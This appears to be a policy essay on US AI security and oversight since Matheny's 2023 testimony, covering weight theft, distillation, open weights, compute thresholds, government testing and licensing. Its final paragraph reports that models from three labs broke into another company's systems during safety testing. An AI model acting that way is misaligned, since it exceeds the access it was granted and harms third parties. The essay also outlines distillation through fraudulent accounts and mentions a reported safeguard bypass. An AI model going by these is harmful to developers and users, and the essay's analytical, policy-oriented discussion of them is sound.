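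Much will depend on how demanding the framework is. It would be natural to build on the Pentagon's existing scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. RAND lists the scheme's top level as just one of many requirements for SL3, so a framework that simply borrowed it would fall well short of protection against states.

SB 53 applies even to developers without defence contracts, and a company can be fined for breaking its own published promises. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer with modest security could comply by describing it accurately. Many companies already publish safety policies voluntarily. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include protecting model weights.

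### A pause to improve security

The open letter asking for a six-month pause came up early in the questioning. Mike Rounds told the witnesses he thought the greater risk was that rivals would "leap ahead" during a pause. He asked whether other countries could be expected to stop, and how slowing down would affect the United States.

Matheny answered that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible", but said that export controls could at least delay China's access to computing power. He thought it unclear how the United States would use the time, and he wanted democracies to keep their lead and set the standards for AI, including safety standards that allies could adopt. Sankar asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days". Lospinoso said that adversaries would keep developing AI, leaving the United States with weaker technology and less influence over the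 ethics of AI.

Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny described the danger of stolen models, then said the strongest argument for a pause was that "our own labs need to get their cybersecurity together". According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, technical problems then interrupted the session. Manchin next asked about data, and nobody returned to the remark, so it is unclear whether Matheny thought the argument was strong enough to justify a pause.

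His two answers are more consistent than they seem. An international pause fails if China secretly keeps training models, but a pause to improve security doesn't need China's agreement. Such a pause is most useful if China is still trying to steal American work, because stronger models are more valuable to steal. Competitors may catch up during the pause, but this matters less to national security if they are also American.

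Three and a half years later, Anthropic, a leading developer, acted on much the same argument. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Investors had apparently already heard of the delay, since Anthropic's prospectus described a postponement of more than a month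 to guard against theft of weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Like Matheny, Amodei rejected a general pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also relied on export controls to make the delay acceptable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's position was that the United States has other means of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the three chip bills that senators wanted to attach to the defence act.

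It is hard to tell from outside how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. In 2024 RAND thought that most of its urgent recommendations would take about a year for a company that made them a priority. A six-week delay could therefore help Anthropic finish work already under way, but it could hardly take a company from SL3 to SL5.

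### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider who does it against the developer's wishes usually breaks the terms of service, but it is much less clear whether this is theft under the law.

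In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier.

RAND included distillation among its 38 methods, and one of its SL3 defences is to limit how many questions each account can ask. That may not be enough, because Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts work out to fewer than 700 each, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. The developer has to notice that the accounts belong together or find out who is behind them. The customer screening in Matheny's contract clauses is therefore more relevant than his cybersecurity requirements. However, he never mentioned distillation, and false identities would be an obvious way to evade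 the screening.

A distilled copy is usually worse than a stolen one. The competitor needs its own capable model to start from and the chips to train it, and it can learn only from the original model's answers. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American models, but nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

### Models that anyone can download

Protecting weights from theft is pointless for an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them for anyone to download. Matheny wanted the government to stop some of these releases. His written statement does not mention this, but he told Manchin that models above a certain size and capability should not be "freely shared around the world". He later included "preventing open sourcing of models that could be used by adversaries maliciously" among the uses of the Defense Production Act. That goes well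 beyond the reports he asked for in writing, and he did not explain how the act would authorise a ban on publication.

His concern was reasonable, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model, watch how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own.

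Supporters of openness point out that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model thoroughly, and that a hospital or a bank can run it without sending private data to another company. Small firms can adapt one cheaply, without depending on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the product. The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan also adopted a strategic argument, that if the world is going to build on free models, it is better for the United States if they are American. The Biden administration had been more cautious, but in July 2024 its Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

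Lospinoso raised a more basic doubt at the hearing, that guarding a model gains only "a time advantage". He compared AI to cryptography, where the methods are public. A rival can learn the idea behind a model from a published paper but still has to pay for an expensive training run, so the comparison is imperfect. But he was largely right that the advantage is temporary. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

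*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most of China's known frontier models as completely open-weight and unprotected, which means they are free to download. By late 2026 many American companies were building products on them because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Matheny had worried about American models reaching China, but the use of Chinese models in America is now more visible. A ban on open releases by American developers would not affect the supply of Chinese models, and it would give American firms that want an open-weight model even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

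There is still a case for guarding the best models, but the benefit is temporary. A stolen model loses most of its value for the thief once an equally good one is free, perhaps within a year. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a year's delay could still matter a great deal, because it gives defenders time to repair them.

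## Giving the government the means to assess AI models

In April 2023 no federal rule required developers to tell the government that they were training a large model or what the model could do. In his statement, Matheny proposed compulsory reports on the training of large models and research on how to test what the models could do.

### How large a model has to be

Matheny suggested that companies should report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He did not define a bit operation. The most likely interpretation is that he was following Commerce's score for chips, which multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Developers at the time trained mostly with 16-bit numbers, so on that interpretation 10²⁷ bit operations would be about 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic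 operations. A more literal count, which includes the steps inside each multiplication, would put the threshold far lower, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of steps.

On the likelier reading, the three figures are poorly matched. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. OpenAI would have had to report the model, even though its training run reached only about 1/200 of the threshold for training runs. And 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach 10²⁷ bit operations, so many owners would have to report clusters that couldn't complete a reportable run in a reasonable time.

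RAND revised the figures within five months. In September 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott suggested 10,000 chips and 10²⁶ operations in his testimony to another Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He described these figures as several times more than any existing system had used. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued on 30 October, used the same figure for training runs and a much higher one for clusters.

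| Source | Cluster | Training run | Time for the smallest reportable cluster to finish the smallest reportable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 1,000 chips | 10²⁷ bit operations | 2 years |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10,000 chips | 10²⁶ operations | 4 months |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s | 10²⁶ operations | 12 days |

The times assume H100s running at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, and real runs are slower. At that speed, a company with 50,000 H100s could have finished a run large enough to be reportable under Biden's order in about three and a half weeks. It would have had to report the run but not its hardware. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

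The order used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had proposed, but required developers to report more than he had suggested. They had to tell Commerce what training they planned, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the discovery of software flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce, wrote guidance on testing, a company that had run no tests did not have to report any results.

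In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The federal duty to report no longer exists, though California's SB 53 still uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

### Whether RAND wrote the order

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 to ask about RAND's role in Biden's order. His letter, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico report. According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. Alstott had used nearly the same job title in his testimony. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial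 recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations to the Senate. The two texts can be compared directly:

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Reports on clusters of 10,000 chips, with security for them and screening of anyone who runs a very large computation | Reports from about 100,000 H100s upwards; planned rules on foreign cloud customers only |
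| A duty on frontier developers to protect models from theft | A duty to describe their protection, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessment, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Reports of red-team results, with no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies could share safety problems | Nothing |
| Customer checks by sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines | A framework to encourage checks; federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that follow it |
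| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no set length |

Five of the six subjects appear in Biden's order, so Cruz was roughly right about the topics, but he was wrong about the substance. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, while the order asked companies for their own results. Alstott was addressing Congress, which can create duties that a president cannot impose alone, and that may explain much of the difference. RAND's drafts may also have been stronger than the order Biden signed.

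Alstott's written testimony doesn't mention a statute, so the use of the Defense Production Act more closely matches Matheny's April statement. However, White House lawyers would have known about the 1950 law without RAND's help. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, while Cruz wrote in his letter that Matheny had openly admitted that RAND assisted the White House. Both can be true if Matheny's staff did the work.

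Much of the letter is about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) says that Matheny could spend it at his discretion, and that he divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million. Later gifts listed in the same Open Philanthropy source and in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) total about another $16 million. Cruz called the foundation the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong. But Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round, according to the Washington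 Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Matheny was himself one of the first five trustees of a body that elects a growing share of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Cruz wrote as though Matheny were still a trustee, but Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. This mistake doesn't refute Cruz's complaint, because Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order.

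What Anthropic gained is less clear. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies, but its reporting thresholds would have burdened the largest developers, including Anthropic, and spared small ones. His argument is stronger against licensing, because a large company can pay for lawyers and withstand the delay.

### Testing before release

Somebody has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. In a hacking test, for instance, evaluators might put the model in a simulated computer network and see how far it gets. A break-in shows that the model can hack, but a failure is weaker evidence, since better instructions or more computing time might have changed the result. The test also doesn't measure what the model can do in biology. Matheny listed "generalizable approaches" to evaluation among his moon shots, and Alstott told senators that the science was still in its infancy.

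The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to work on this. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other frontier developers. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 but kept the testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

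By then the White House wanted a larger role. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after industry fears of overregulation had delayed it. The order gives the government up to 30 days with new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

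Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to attack and defend computers. The NSA's director then decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. They might include hospitals, banks or utilities. These steps are voluntary for developers, and the order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

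The new test depends on what a model can do, whereas Matheny's thresholds depended on its size. Size thresholds go out of date quickly. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year, as Fist estimated, then after three years a developer needs about a sixty-fourth of the original budget to build a model with the same ability, and can stay far below a limit that would once have covered it. But officials can count chips before training starts, whereas they can test a model only after the company has built it and handed it over. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

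Nobody outside the process can say how well it works. The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and went through it with companies three days later, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in mid-October that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments. There is no public count of the models the NSA has designated, or of releases that a review has changed.

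Some secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, or help a developer train its model to pass. Secrecy about the names of the participants and the rules for choosing partners is harder to defend. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. In June officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, so outsiders lost a source of information.

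### Licences

Under questioning, Matheny had called for a licensing regime. Trump's order disclaims one, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has built one anyway. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The paper concludes that developers will now treat voluntary government requests as mandatory.

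The June decision shows some of the risks of licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards rather than any formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. The James Madison Institute, which opposes licensing, warned that even a well-designed choke point will become a political tool for whoever controls it later. It prefers that laboratories voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law.

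Delay also has drawbacks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. An American licence, like a ban on open releases, would not bind Chinese developers. If publishing a model counts as speech under the First Amendment, a licensing law would probably need clear criteria, quick decisions and access to the courts.

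The voluntary approach is weak because a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short. In June, the government blocked a model without a licensing law, using powers that Congress had written for exports, which weakens the case that avoiding such a law keeps politics out of releases. Under a statute, Anthropic could at least have known what standard it had to meet. That seems a better argument for legislation than any Matheny offered in 2023, but it depends on Congress setting real limits on the licensing agency.

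Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Matheny wanted. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress that would create a regulator within Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026. Trump's disclaimer would not block these bills, because it limits only how agencies can interpret his own order.

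### Foreign AI and automated hacking

Matheny also wanted the Pentagon to help the intelligence services learn much more about AI in adversary states, including who builds it, who funds it and which chips it runs on. Most of their work on this is secret, but CAISI has done some of it publicly. In September 2025 it published tests that found DeepSeek's models weaker and less secure than American ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but it is much harder to find out what a Chinese laboratory has not released or how much compute it owns.

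Matheny had suggested hiring industry experts for this work on a short-term or part-time basis. In December 2025, the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit technologists, and Executive Order 14409 called for more cybersecurity hiring through the program. The Tech Force had hired ten people by early June, according to Washington Technology.

Matheny had borrowed outside experts while working in the White House. The Washington Examiner obtained records showing that he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of it. Cruz objected that experts on such loans might shape policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered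 only to Biden and senior White House staff. Any such scheme will probably raise the same suspicion, because few people understand frontier AI and most of those who do have worked for a company or foundation with an interest in it.

Matheny's first recommendation was that the Pentagon's cyber strategies and red teams keep up with AI. Biden's order required the department to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Trump's order required it to prioritise defending its own systems, and created a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs. The NSA's benchmarks come closest to the tracking of offensive AI that Matheny asked for. The Pentagon has not made public how much its red teams have changed.

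Matheny's example was "the automated development of cyber weapons". In his spoken testimony he added "or at least development that requires much shorter timelines", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had made officials in Washington worry about how fast AI can find weaknesses across computer networks, Washington Technology reported. Finding a usable flaw is a large part of making a cyber weapon, so these models have probably shortened the work already.

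OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that one of their models broke into another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan reported in August. Matheny's warning was therefore sound, at least in the cautious version he gave in his spoken testimony. The Pentagon's red teams could use the same skill to find flaws in its networks before an adversary does, if their models are as strong as the adversary's.
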